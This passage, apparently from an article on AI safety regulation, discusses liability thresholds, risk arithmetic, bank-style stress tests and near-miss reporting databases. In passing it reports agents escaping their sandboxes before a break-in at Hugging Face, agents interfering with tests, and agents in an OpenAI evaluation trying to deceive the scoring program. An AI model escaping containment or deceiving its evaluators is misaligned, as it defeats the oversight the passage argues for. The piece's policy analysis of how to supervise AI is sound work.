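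Anthropic has proposed an American law that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. That threshold defines which harms matter, but a tolerance for ruin would also need a probability, a period and an industry-wide limit. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 50 years, for example, would require an annual risk below about 1 in 5,000. Five developers with equal, independent risks would each have to stay below 1 in 25,000.

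A developer could not use its safety record to show that it met this limit. Confirming even the whole industry's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 years without a disaster. Developers would have to argue from how their systems work and what their safeguards can withstand, and an independent reviewer would have to check the argument.

Stress tests suit this situation because they don't require a probability. A supervisor could assume that hundreds of agents had escaped their sandboxes, as they did before the break-in at Hugging Face, and test whether the developer could detect and stop them. It could then make the scenario more severe until the safeguards failed. AI is harder to test than a bank in one respect, because AI agents, unlike a loan portfolio, can interfere with the test. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation tried to deceive the scoring program.

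This makes independent supervision more important. After 2008, regulators trusted banks' models only if they kept passing outside tests, and a desk that failed could lose permission to use its own model. AI supervisors could similarly withdraw permission to deploy a system when a developer's predictions about its behaviour proved wrong. They would need access to the systems and enough expertise to challenge the developer. Trout thinks most of that expertise is now inside the AI companies.

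Near misses would give supervisors some of the evidence that a record of losses can't. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for American aviation, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Weil's proposal could discourage this reporting, since a developer that might owe $10 billion for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it. Courts could weaken that incentive by reserving the heaviest damages for near misses that developers failed to report.
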